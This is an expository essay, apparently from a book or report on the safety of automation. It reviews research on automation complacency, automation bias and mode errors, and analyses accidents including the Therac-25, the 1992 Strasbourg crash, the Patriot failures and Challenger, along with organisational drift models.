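Bainbridge also held that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She relied on the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose research into why wartime radar operators missed signals was published in full in 1950. In his best-known test, servicemen watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which it did twelve times in each half-hour at irregular intervals. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and over a quarter in the later ones. The decline was rapid, and missing a quarter of all signals makes a safeguard a poor one, but the men still caught most of them.

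Unlike Mackworth's servicemen, a pilot or plant operator usually has plenty to do besides watching. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks at once on a simulated flight display. The participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and balanced the fuel in two tanks by hand, while a program monitored four gauges and corrected any that strayed. The program missed some of the 16 faults that occurred every ten minutes. The participants knew it was imperfect and had ten seconds to catch each fault it missed.

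The program's reliability stayed constant for half of the participants. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 for the others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. This second group soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the program missed. The constant-reliability group caught far fewer, and the gap grew over the 12 blocks. The experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not catch up.

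This reduced checking of a system that has usually worked is called automation complacency. In this experiment, people whose program caught only 9 of 16 faults were as inattentive as those whose program caught 14, so constant reliability, even at a poor level, was enough to produce complacency.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants in all. When people had only the gauges to watch, as a control, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. The competing tasks therefore contributed heavily to the misses, which boredom alone cannot explain.

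The experimenters had also told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people sample instruments, later objected that someone who rarely checks a gauge that rarely needs attention may be dividing their time sensibly. To prove complacency, an experimenter has to show that people looked less often than an ideal observer would have. Moray's objection is a good reason not to blame the operator, but it doesn't make the arrangement any safer, because even an operator who divides their time sensibly will miss some failures.

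Bainbridge had already warned that if designers made a machine fail now and then to keep people alert, operators would stop trusting it. Designers could instead hand the task back to the person regularly. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues also tried this with 24 adults, who worked for ten minutes by hand, ten with one task automated, and ten by hand again. Automating one task generally improved performance on the others, though the benefit shrank with practice, and the researchers found no lasting decline in performance when people resumed manual control. Ten minutes is far too short to show whether a skill would survive years of disuse.

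### Following wrong advice

Machines that give advice bring a further risk called automation bias, in which people follow the advice, or assume all is well because the machine gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid in a simulated flight task with people who did not. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the design and results in detail.

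Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. On average, each person produced these results:

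| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses on the 6 events when the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | (none given) |
| Total correct, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In the 1999 paper, the group with the aid made fewer errors than the unaided group over all 100 events but did worse on the 12 events where the aid failed. Many of the aided group's errors were on those 12. The abstract describes the unaided group as the better performers, which is fair for the 12 events but not for the full 100. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called the unaided group's advantage grounds for alarm about modern cockpits.

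The aided students gained about 11 correct responses each on ordinary events and lost about 6 on the others. If an error on one of those other events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary one, the aid does more harm than good. Such errors could well be that harmful in a cockpit, because designers tend to automate the warnings that matter most.

The experiment also shows why a person is a weaker backup than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. Unaided students missed 3% of the six critical events. A designer who assumed that aided students would miss the same share when the aid was silent would expect about 0.2 misses per 100 events, but the actual figure was 2.4, more than 13 times as high. The aid's silence made students more likely to miss an event, so the two safeguards were not independent.

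Excessive faith in the aid does not explain this well. The aided students thought it notified them of about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still relied on it. Telling people that a machine is fallible may therefore achieve little. In a further experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of events they missed when the aid was silent. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

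### Taking back control

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested Bainbridge's point about the operator's current picture of the system in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made a series of navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. Its role ranged from none to making every decision. When it failed and people had to continue alone, those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people watching decisions instead of making them. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in the decisions.

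Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) studied whether airline pilots' skills fade with automation in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use, in both routine and unusual situations. Most pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

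This supports only half of what Bainbridge wrote about deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work. She thought hand skills would deteriorate along with knowledge, but the pilots' hand skills mostly lasted. However, the sample was only sixteen pilots, and nobody had tested them before they moved to automated aircraft. Most airline pilots learn to fly by hand on simpler aircraft, so Casner's pilots may have been relying on earlier skills, just as Bainbridge suspected of the first plant monitors. Still, if an airline responded to fears of deskilling only by scheduling more hand-flown landings, its pilots would be practising the skill that had lasted best.

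### Stages and levels of automation

So far "more automation" has been a loose phrase. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens made it more precise by dividing a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. A ship avoiding a collision makes a simple example:

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
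|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar shows every echo | Radar picks out the ships that matter |
| Analysing information | The officer estimates each ship's course | The computer predicts which ships will pass too close |
| Selecting a decision | The computer lists possible turns | The computer chooses one turn |
| Carrying out the action | The officer steers | The autopilot steers |

The scale for choosing decisions and actions has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it acts on that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person. The step from 5 to 6 is a small change for a programmer but a large one for a person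 who isn't paying attention, because the computer now acts if they don't respond.

The three recommended that designers first consider how a given level of automation affects people's workload, understanding, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the machine is and what its errors would lead to. They were fairly comfortable with heavy automation of the first two stages if the equipment was reliable, but more cautious about high levels of automated decision-making where a mistake could be dangerous, except when people have no time to respond.

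Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested whether this caution was justified in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, which combined the results of 18 experiments. They counted automation as greater if it reached a later stage or a higher level within a stage. With more automation, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

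Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Designers therefore face a trade-off, with no single best level of automation. A worse outcome after a failure can be acceptable if the machine almost never fails. The analysis is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size, and a designer needs to know both their size and the failure rate to judge the trade-off for a particular system.

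### From the laboratory to the workplace

Automation in laboratory studies has to fail often because experiments are short. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events and Parasuraman's program missed between 12.5% and 44% of faults, far more than any airline would tolerate. People monitoring real systems wait much longer for a failure, which probably makes them less ready for it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues thought complacency could still limit performance with automation that was 99% reliable or better, although they had not tested this. On the other hand, professionals have more training and experience than student participants, and their lives may depend on catching a failure.

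Professional experience does not fully protect people from these errors. Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in 1998 that airline pilots in a simulator also missed events that the automation did not flag and followed its false warnings. Strauch cites a similar result from simulated driving, where people in highly automated cars took considerably longer to brake when another vehicle cut in, whether or not they had used such automation before.

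The lumberjack effect has not generalized as well. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find it among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). A control room crew has more sources of information and more tasks than a student watching a screen for one program to fail. On present evidence, designers can assume that professionals will sometimes miss what a machine misses, but they cannot use laboratory figures to predict how often.

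### Unresolved ironies and disputed remedies

After reviewing three decades of accidents, Strauch concluded that the ironies of automation remained unresolved. His most telling evidence is a recurring error. In 1984 a DC-10 ran off a runway in New York because it landed about 30 knots too fast. In 2009 a Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam, and in 2013 a Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco, because they were flying too slowly. In all three cases the pilots believed the automatic throttle was controlling their speed and did not check. Airlines study accident reports closely, and identical errors are rare in the industry, so it is striking that pilots were still making this one almost 30 years later.

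The airline in the San Francisco accident had also done the opposite of what Bainbridge recommended, requiring pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraging even occasional manual flying. She had listed calling in someone more experienced as part of the monitor's job, but this did not always help. When an oil pipeline broke in Michigan in 2010, control room staff misread the alarms for over 17 hours and restarted the pumps twice. The supervisors they consulted agreed with the wrong diagnosis.

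Major airline accidents in the United States became far rarer between the early 1980s, when two or three a year were not uncommon, and 2017. Strauch gave part of the credit to automatic warnings of terrain, bad weather and other aircraft, and he did not claim that automation had made these industries more dangerous. His examples show that the failures Bainbridge described still happen, but they cannot show how often, because nobody investigates the flights on which the person monitoring noticed the problem in time. He thought the ironies would last as long as nobody could guarantee a faultless machine, a view that is hard to refute because it would hold even if accidents almost disappeared.

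He looked for improvement mainly from research, better training, and designs with fewer functions. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, are more sceptical of the usual remedies, which they list as training, procedures, design and automation. They argue that all four treat variation in how people work as a defect, when systems depend on it. Designers plan for work as they imagine it, and workers have to adapt when the actual work differs. In one study of heart surgery, staff had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen.

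Stricter rules could make such a system worse, and Hollnagel and Dekker cite evidence that departing from procedure is sometimes safer in unusual situations. Skitka's finding that training did not reduce missed events also fits their argument. But variation causes accidents as well as preventing them. The second mate on the cruise ship was adapting to circumstances when he took the wheel, and so were the operators who cut back the cooling water at Three Mile Island. Hollnagel and Dekker acknowledge that variation has to stay within acceptable limits, but they give little help in finding those limits before an accident happens.

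Hollnagel and Dekker suggest that designers ask workers what gets in their way and which of the system's demands are the most stupid. This would have exposed the problem with the surgical monitor, because staff dealt with it before every operation. It is less likely to expose the automatic throttle that stops controlling speed under certain conditions, because the pilots at San Francisco did not know that it could stop. For such faults, Strauch's call for simpler machines and better training is more promising. However, neither he nor Hollnagel and Dekker offer a controlled comparison of accident rates with and without their remedies.

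## Software takes over control, 1985–2000

The automatic throttle at San Francisco did one of many jobs that computers took over on airliners from the 1980s on. Meanwhile, makers of other dangerous machines were replacing physical safety devices with software. Software is cheaper than extra hardware and does not wear out. However, it can contain a mistake from the start that has no effect until rare conditions arise, and users can lose track of what it is doing even if it contains no mistake.

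### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because a filter that evened out the X-rays absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the X-ray current came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

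The Therac-20, an earlier model, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically block unsafe operation). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. A single programmer had developed the software over several years with little documentation, reusing code from earlier machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

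Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After most faults the machine only paused, and the operator could resume treatment up to five times by pressing the P key. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Another operator testified that she had learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. Operators therefore had good reason to treat a pause as a nuisance.

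AECL installed eleven machines. Six patients received massive overdoses, when a typical single dose was about 200 rads.

| Accident | Harm to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads; she lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible; did not investigate when she sued |
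| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads; she died of her cancer, but would have needed a new hip | Blamed a switch, though it could not reproduce the failure; changed the design and claimed a 100,000-fold improvement in safety |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | A smaller overdose; she needed skin grafts | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases |
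| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads; he died five months later | Could not reproduce the fault; said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | He died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault once the hospital's physicist had explained how |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads instead of 86; he died in April | Found a second software fault and announced an independent check on the turntable |

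The Tyler accidents began with a typing error. The operator entered "x" for X-rays out of habit when she needed "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen. But the program had treated the data as complete when the cursor first reached the bottom, and had begun setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. Because of a coding error, it checked for changes only at the start of that period. If she finished within eight seconds, the screen showed electrons and another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam kept its X-ray settings, and the software did not check whether they matched the turntable position.

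The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". Because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors, it reported a dose of only 6 units of the 202 the operator had requested. She pressed P to proceed, and the beam hit the first Tyler patient again as he was getting up to find help after feeling a burning shock. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken that day.

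AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine without finding the fault. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator repeated exactly what she had done and found that the fault depended on typing speed. She typed fast because she was experienced, so her skill made the overdose more likely. AECL then wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter mentioned neither the defect nor the danger.

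Leveson and Turner trace the last overdose to a different mistake. While an operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable's position whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. Assuming random timing, a tester who pressed the button 100 times would have a 68% chance of never seeing the fault.

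The best evidence that the missing hardware mattered comes from the Therac-20, which had the same editing fault that killed two people at Tyler, Texas. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew on the university's Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began using it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing triggered the fault, but the protective circuits kept the beam off, so the only result was blown fuses. The circuits had also made the fault easy to ignore, and AECL reused code from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25, which lacked them.

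In this case automation seems to have increased risk as well as moved it. Leveson and Turner cite a description of the overdoses as the worst series of radiation accidents in the 35-year history of medical accelerators. Earlier machines may have been less safe than their record suggests, though, since a government study found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

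Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on software errors alone. In 1985, Canadian regulators and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had asked AECL for an independent device to check the turntable. AECL did not fit one until after the sixth overdose, although the device would have protected patients from faults nobody had yet found. Coding errors also rarely cause software-related accidents. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that almost all such accidents have involved flawed requirements, meaning the program did what its designers had specified but the specification was wrong.

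### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode error occurs when a user takes an action that fits one setting of a machine while the machine is in another. The drift at Atlanta, where pushing a knob did something different from turning it, involved a similar error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes such errors as a joint breakdown, because they require both a user who has lost track of the setting and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different settings. Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases in which an automated system does something its users did not expect.

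Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied how airline pilots used the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly a programmed route. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline (Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). Of the 135 who replied (15%), about two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Surprises were less common among pilots with more than 1,200 hours on the aircraft. Pilots with incidents to report were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages are less useful than the incidents the pilots described.

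In one incident, a controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Once the crew worked out why and started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. Pilots also submitted 28 reports of modes changing without a command. For example, the system switched modes if a climb or descent was so steep that the airspeed left a safe range.

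Sarter and Woods then built the reported problems into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it individually, of whom fourteen had experience with the aircraft and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded each pilot's actions and answers on a prepared sheet.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any one routine task, such as changing the route, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven less familiar tasks. When asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. If left connected, it would have pushed the engines back to take-off power after the pilot had closed the throttles. When the signal that guides an aircraft to the runway failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although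 they were looking at the display from which it had vanished. The experienced pilots did clearly better on only three tasks, so ordinary flying had not filled most of the gaps in their knowledge.

Some of these results come from asking pilots questions rather than watching them fly, and a pilot who forgets the throttle in conversation might remember it when it moves under his hand. The study also had no comparison group of pilots in older cockpits. It therefore shows that competent pilots had gaps in their understanding of their aircraft, but not that they were more likely to crash. In a later paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods describe the problem as a drawback of flexibility. More options let the pilot handle more situations, but he has to know them all and keep track of which one is active.

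### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in eastern France. The pilots could use one knob to set the descent as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed, depending on the mode. The panel showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33".

The approach required an angle of about 3.3 degrees, which at the aircraft's speed meant losing roughly 800 feet a minute. The aircraft instead descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain about a minute later. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

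The French commission of inquiry could not determine with certainty why the descent was so steep. It thought it rather probable that the crew had confused the modes or selected the wrong value, and it considered a failure of the control panel highly unlikely without ruling it out. Popular accounts often treat the mode error as established.

The commissioners were more certain that the crew had failed to notice the resulting descent, despite a nose-down attitude, a rising airspeed and a vertical speed four times too high. The pilots had changed their approach plan late, were busy lining up with the runway and made few cross-checks. Air Inter had not fitted its aircraft with ground proximity warning systems, which might have given the crew a last chance to avoid the crash. Airbus later changed the panel to show vertical speed in full, as "-3300". The change was sensible whatever had caused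 the crash, because it was cheap and the two displays were easy to confuse.

### Accident rates across generations of airliners

Computerised airliners have had a lower fatal accident rate than earlier jets, although a passenger in 1992 had reason to think them dangerous, since Strasbourg was the A320's third fatal crash in under four years of service. Airbus's accident statistics divide jets into four generations: the first jets of the 1950s, those with better autopilots from the 1960s, those with screens and flight management systems from the 1980s, and "fly-by-wire" aircraft, starting with the A320, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. Each generation has had a lower lifetime fatal accident rate than the one before, from roughly three per million flights for the first to around 0.1 for the fourth. In 2024, the International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal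 accidents in 40.6 million airline flights, including those by propeller aircraft, or 0.17 per million.

Newer aircraft are safer partly for reasons other than automation. Engines, radar coverage, weather forecasts and pilot training improved over the same decades, and older jets often go to poorer airlines that fly to less well-equipped airports. Comparing aircraft generations within the same years removes some of these differences, and the newest aircraft still have better safety records.

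The types of accident provide more specific evidence. Crashes into terrain became much rarer with the third generation, which gave pilots a map of their position, and losses of control became rarer with the fourth, whose computers were meant to prevent them. But airlines could also add terrain warnings to older aircraft, and Airbus has an interest in showing that fly-by-wire works. Airbus also counts the Boeing 737 MAX, introduced in 2017, as third-generation, so the two MAX crashes do not affect the figure for the fourth. Automation probably prevented many more deaths than mode errors caused, though nobody has isolated its share of the improvement in safety.

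### Developers and users of military software

Pilots and radiation therapists struggled with software that others had designed, perhaps partly because of how organisations buy it. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) makes this argument about the American armed forces. He blames the "waterfall" model of development, in which contractors fix the requirements first, then design, build and test in sequence. Users mostly try the system at the end, when changing the design is expensive. As a result, confusing interfaces survive, developers never learn how people will use the product, and known faults stay unrepaired.

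Ding illustrates the second problem with the Patriot missile defence system. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software converted the count to seconds with a slightly inaccurate value for one-tenth. The error was about 0.000000095 seconds per count. After 100 hours of continuous operation, it had grown to

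3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds,

in which time a Scud travels more than half a kilometre, so the system looked for the missile in the wrong place. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not give it priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it. The correction reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare altitude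 readings from different times, either in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting that lasted a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown does not mention RCA, though it mentions the captain over 70 times.

In Ding's third case, Patriot batteries in the Iraq War shot down one British and one American aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. A battery also locked onto a third aircraft, whose pilot destroyed the battery. The Patriot had already had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft in training exercises, and a Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

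Perrow would expect such accidents from complex, tightly coupled systems, and high reliability researchers would look at the crew's training and culture. Ding objects that both approaches start too late, once the armed forces are using the system, and leave out the contractors. He also thinks many of these failures were predictable, whereas Perrow's normal accidents come from interactions that nobody foresaw. Even an excellent crew may struggle with a display when it is too late to change its design.

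The older theories still partly explain his own cases. On the Vincennes, the computer may have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier, so that the crew read the wrong altitude. One officer was so uncomfortable with computers that he stuck notes on his screen. In one of the Patriot shootdowns, radars operating close together may have produced a false missile track, an interaction that would have been hard to predict.

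Ding's only contrasting case is software that the Air Force developed in short cycles and used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. One case is too little evidence to show that this method lowers accident rates. Listening to users can also introduce hazards. When operators complained that entering treatments on the Therac-25 took too long, AECL let them copy data by pressing the return key, and this shortcut contributed to several of the overdoses. The same users later found the editing fault and pressed for hardware safeguards. Their feedback was valuable in both cases, but someone still had to check how each request would affect patients.

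## How organisations drift towards accidents, from Challenger to AI laboratories

Therapists using the Therac-25 grew used to its malfunction messages because treatment usually continued without visible harm. A whole organisation can get used to warnings in the same way, even if its engineers study each one carefully. Researchers call this drift, meaning that everyday practice gradually moves towards the limits of safe operation. Their standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

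### Damage to the O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments, helped lift the shuttle. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, one as a backup for the other, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings.

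Engineers objected to the design of the booster joint before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing, which could prevent the backup O-ring from sealing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He later wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign, one of which warned of "catastrophic failure". The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found no reply to either. Over the next few years, NASA came to accept damage that the joint's designers had not expected.

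| Date | What engineers learned | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | The backup ring could stop working as the joint opened | Removed the joint's "redundant" label, then waived the rule requiring redundancy, a week before a launch |
| February to March 1984 | Gas damaged two more rings on the tenth flight; Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory | Accepted Thiokol's figures as a sufficient margin and kept flying |
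| April to July 1985 | Gas eroded a backup ring, so the main ring had failed | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then regularly waived it |

The 1984 calculation left a margin of 0.005 inches, or less than 6%, against a kind of damage that the original design had ruled out.

The pressure check meant to confirm that the booster seals worked probably made damage to them more common. Technicians pumped air between the rings, and NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. A Thiokol manager concluded in April 1984 that the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty, through which hot gas would reach the rings. The commissioners' flight-by-flight table lists burnt or heated seals on two of the first nine flights and on 12 of the next 15, though the boosters from one of the first nine were lost at sea.

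### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had previously studied corporate misconduct and expected to find it in the Challenger case too, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) instead describes people who followed the rules and sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that some signals looked mixed to them because a damaged flight would be followed by a clean one. In 1984, for example, three flights came back with damaged seals and the next two did not. Other signals seemed weak because they came from freak conditions. In January 1985, for example, soot passed a main O-ring and heat reached its backup after unusually cold weather. Eventually the damage became so routine that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

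Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. People find a departure from expected performance, examine it, formally accept it and carry on. When nothing terrible happens, the accepted departure becomes the standard for judging the next one.

NASA's schedule and budget made this easier. Managers halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Vaughan also blames "structural secrecy". Senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for their information, so four levels of review mostly approved the judgement made at the lowest level, even though nobody hid the O-ring damage.

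The commissioners judged the managers more harshly. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises their view that managers knew or should have known of the danger, failed to tell senior officials and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. Some details also fit poorly with Vaughan's picture of rule-following. The 1983 waiver bypassed the board that normally handled such requests, and staff kept describing the joint as redundant in documents long after NASA had withdrawn the label. The Presidential Commission noted with surprise that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch.

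During that call, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in the forecast cold, and their managers and NASA's overruled them. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA. But they did not use all the data they had. The joints between the booster segments, which worried the engineers, had been damaged on all four launches with a joint temperature below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer launches from which NASA recovered the boosters. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.4% chance that all four cold flights were among the seven with damage. That figure makes the evidence look a little stronger than it was, since 65°F is an easy dividing line to choose after seeing the results. But the joint was at 31°F on the morning of the launch, 22 degrees colder than on any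 earlier flight. Vaughan explains well why NASA kept flying through 1984 and 1985, but her account is less convincing as a defence of the final decision to launch.

The best support for Vaughan's theory came in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. Insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch, a kind of damage that NASA had also come to accept. The investigators found that NASA had never given its new central safety office the authority that the Challenger commissioners had recommended, and that local safety offices still got their money from the programmes they oversaw. Vaughan had published her explanation seven years earlier, so it came close to a successful prediction. However, she worked on the investigators' staff, and they compared their findings with her book, so their agreement with her is not independent evidence.

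### Layers, boundaries and practical drift

The British psychologist James Reason proposed a more general model of accidents, in which an organisation's defences are like slices of Swiss cheese. Some of the holes are active failures, the errors and violations of people doing the work. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers or managers created earlier without realising it. Harm occurs when holes in every slice line up. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts this approach with the older habit of focusing on the unsafe acts of front-line staff.

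Reason's model implies that an organisation can prevent accidents by repairing latent conditions, whichever error would have come last. It explains less about why the holes grow. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes them as opening and closing at random, but a common pressure could also widen them all together. If a plant has four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten, all four fail together once in 10,000 demands. If budget cuts make each of them fail one time in five, all four fail together once in 625 demands. That is 16 times as often, although each department has seen its own failures only double.

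The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave a reason to expect such a common pressure in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures work as moving around a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the firm goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third an accident can happen. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do it. Both pressures move it towards the safety boundary, which nobody has marked. Where there are several layers of defence, breaching one has no visible effect, so people get no warning that they are near the boundary. How far one person can safely go also depends on what people in other departments have already done.

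Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. Staff in different parts of the company and at its suppliers had added equipment, carried too many passengers, accepted overloaded lorries, moved the ship to an unfamiliar berth and hurried its departures. Each choice saved time or money, and nobody who made one of these choices could see the others.

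If Rasmussen is right, removing the immediate cause of an accident only postpones it, because some other ordinary slip will set it off. Adding a safety margin may also help less than expected, because people adapt to it. He gives anti-lock brakes as an example, and the ships' officers who used radar to go faster in fog adapted in the same way. He expected safety campaigns to work only while they continued, and preferred to show people the boundary of safe operation and let them practise near it.

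These pressures do not always make organisations less safe. Airlines became much safer over several decades of fierce competition. Rasmussen's model includes an opposing pressure from safety campaigns, so it is compatible with improvement as well as decline. An investigator can use it to decide what to look for, but not to determine which way a particular organisation is moving.

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. A radar aircraft was controlling both flights. Scott Snook, an American army officer, explains the shootdown through "practical drift", which his publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He studied how this drift arose between groups that had each adapted sensibly to their own work.

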